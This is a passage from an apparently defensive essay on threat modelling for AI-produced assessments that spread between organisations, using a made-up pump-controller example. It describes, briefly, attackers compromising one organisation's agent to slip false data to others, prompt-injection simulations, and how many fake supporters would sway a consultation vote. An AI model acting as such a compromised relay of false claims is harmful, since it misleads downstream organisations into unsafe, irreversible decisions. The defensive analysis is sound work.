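These comparisons treat every adoption as equally harmful. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 utilities are very large, and that a wrong decision at one of them does 100 times as much harm as one at any other adopter. About six of the ten will accept the verdict. These ten could also test the controller before relying on the assessment. If the test is reliable, it prevents about six direct adoptions and, on average, nine later ones. The table counts one unit of harm for each ordinary adopter and 100 for each large utility.

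| Intervention | Adopters | Harm if the large utilities read the assessment on days 1–5 | Harm if they read it on days 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal after day 10 only | 300 | 894 | 894 |
| Withdrawal after day 5 | 150 | 744 | 150 |
| Withdrawal after day 10, with R cut to 0.3 | 171 | 765 | 765 |
| Withdrawal after day 10, with tests at the ten large utilities | 285 | 285 | 285 |

Testing at ten utilities barely reduces the number of adopters, but it reduces harm more than the other two interventions if the large utilities buy early, because they have already accepted the verdict by day 5. If they buy a few days later, early withdrawal reaches them in time and reduces harm more than testing does. The ranking therefore depends on when the most exposed readers arrive, which the total number of adopters doesn't show.

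The ten could share one test and save nine weeks of engineering time. They would then all depend on the same test report, so the threat model should include that report as another shared analysis.

### Extra entries for a public consultation

In the water authority's consultation, the pump table would still apply to any factual claim residents read, but the modeller would have to add several entries.

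- The assets include fair representation and legitimacy. A modeller can make the first more concrete by stating, for example, that the summary must mention any objection that a quarter of a group shares.
- The likely attackers include people whom the process exists to serve. The authority can exclude a fake resident, but it can't exclude a real one for exaggerating.
- The organiser is a suspect as well. If the authority wants the plan to pass, it shouldn't be the only party that can edit the threat model.
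- The vote has a margin that an attacker must overcome. If a fraction s of a group of n people supports a statement and the threshold is t, passing it takes at least n(t − s) / (1 − t) fake supporters. In a group of 50 with a 60% threshold, the 13 needed at 50% support fall to three at 58%. The authority won't know the margin beforehand, so it should plan for a close vote and recheck the registrations if it gets one.
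- Confidentiality becomes an asset too, because some residents may not comment if the authority publishes everything they write.
- Some effects are hard to reverse. The authority can correct a biased summary in an hour, but residents who have read it may already have changed their minds or given up on the process. A second vote wouldn't restore the position before the first one.

In the pump case, the publisher can recall a wrong verdict by telling a utility about the error. A consultation instead needs an agreed way for participants to challenge the result, a deadline for challenges that falls before the authority acts on the result, and someone other than the authority to judge them.

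### Who can see the graph and who is responsible

Nobody can see the whole reuse graph of the pump assessment. The publisher knows who downloaded it, and each utility knows what its own agent read and wrote. A company that hosts the model behind many purchasing agents may see more than either, because its customers have to send it their data. But it sees only its own customers' requests, and many customers would object if it searched those requests to trace a claim.

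Ko and colleagues describe a similar case. An attacker compromises one organisation's agent and slips plausible false data into its output, and a second organisation acts on it. The second organisation can't easily find the cause because the two keep separate logs, with different retention rules and auditing tools, and privacy law and other rules often prevent them from pooling those logs. Ko and colleagues add that a language model mixes its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which one produced a given output. This makes a complete trace unlikely, but a simple record of which documents an agent opened would still narrow the search. The paper describes plausible attacks and doesn't measure how often they happen. Ko and colleagues still want the field to pause large-scale deployment of systems that span organisations until basic protections exist.

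Each organisation could record where it got a claim and whom it gave the claim to, then pass any recall notice to those recipients. Nobody would need a complete map of who reused the claim, and most business relationships would stay private. But a notice would be less likely to arrive with each handover. If each organisation passes on a notice 90% of the time, a reader four handovers from the publisher gets it only about 66% of the time. Readers far from the source should therefore have a second way to find out, such as a public register of withdrawn assessments that their agents check before an irreversible decision.

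Responsibility is just as scattered. Ko and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations lack a common authority and may put their owners' interests first. In the pump case, a withdrawal embarrasses the publisher, but most of the harm from a delay falls on the utilities. Most eventual adopters never dealt with the publisher.

One workable division gives each party the duties that only it can perform. The publisher would correct the verdict and notify everyone who downloaded it. The operator of the assessing agent would record the agent's instructions and model version and report any unauthorised change. Each utility would decide how much evidence it needs before connecting a device, and would warn the readers of its own brief. Contracts could set deadlines for the publisher and operator, but they couldn't bind a stranger who found a brief online, so a regulator or an association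 of utilities would be a better host for the register.

This division wouldn't settle who pays when a utility connects an unsafe controller. The utility made the decision, but it may have had no practical way to find the error in the assessment. Full liability might lead the publisher to stop publishing assessments, or to attach so many conditions that the assessments became unusable. But if the utility carried all the liability, the publisher would have little reason to pay for checks.

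### What nobody can estimate yet

The figures in the pump example are exact because they are made up. Real adoption rates are uncertain, even for one claim and one model, because a publisher doesn't know what its readers' agents will ask. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that the rate can depend heavily on how an agent words its question.

Nobody has measured R for false claims in ordinary work across organisations either. If R in the pump case could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, a withdrawal after day 10 would leave between 200 and 600 adopters. That range includes two-thirds, the value at which halving R and halving the time to withdrawal do equal good, so the publisher can't tell which would do more. But withdrawing the assessment in half the time would halve the total for any R below 1. When the inputs are this uncertain, an intervention that works across the whole range is a better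 choice than one that looks best for a single estimate.

It is also unclear how often shared analyses are corrupt, how many of the corrupt ones an attacker caused, and how much harm typically results when someone adopts one. Without knowing how often analyses are corrupt, a publisher can compare defences against a false verdict but can't tell whether any of them is worth using.

Some of these figures would be easy to improve. A publisher could put a distinctive but true detail in each assessment, such as a test's reference number, and count how many later documents repeat it. This would measure copying rather than belief and would miss documents that reword the claim, but it would give a rough idea of the reuse graph. To measure adoption, a utility could run a rehearsal in which it puts a false assessment in a sealed copy of its purchasing system and sees what its agent recommends. MITRE's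 *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes playbooks for simulating attacks on AI systems, with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots among the first scenarios.

### The objection that the model is too broad

A threat model that includes manufacturers, insiders, voters, model developers and honest mistakes may be too broad to use. Almost anything can make an analysis false, and a long list can hide the few threats that matter. An AI system can easily produce such a list, as the 1,700 candidates in the review by Nguyen and colleagues show. A small publisher couldn't assess even the final 193.

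The threat model becomes much narrower when it starts from one claim and one decision. A threat belongs in the pump table only if it could change the verdict or stop a correction from reaching a utility before the utility connects the controller. Theft of a customer list could be serious, but it belongs in the publisher's ordinary security plan. The publisher can also use existing frameworks for whole entries, such as OWASP's guidance for the assessing agent's memory and STRIDE for the document store. It then mostly has to analyze the reuse graph, honest mistakes, irreversible decisions and the recall.

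The objection is stronger when it comes to effort. An engineer can test the controller in a week, so a threat model for that verdict alone shouldn't take longer than the test. It makes more sense to write one threat model for everything the same agent produces with the same sources and checks, and to add a few lines for each product. A publisher with a million claims can't write even a few lines for each, so it would have to group them by type and examine individually only those with the largest expected loss.
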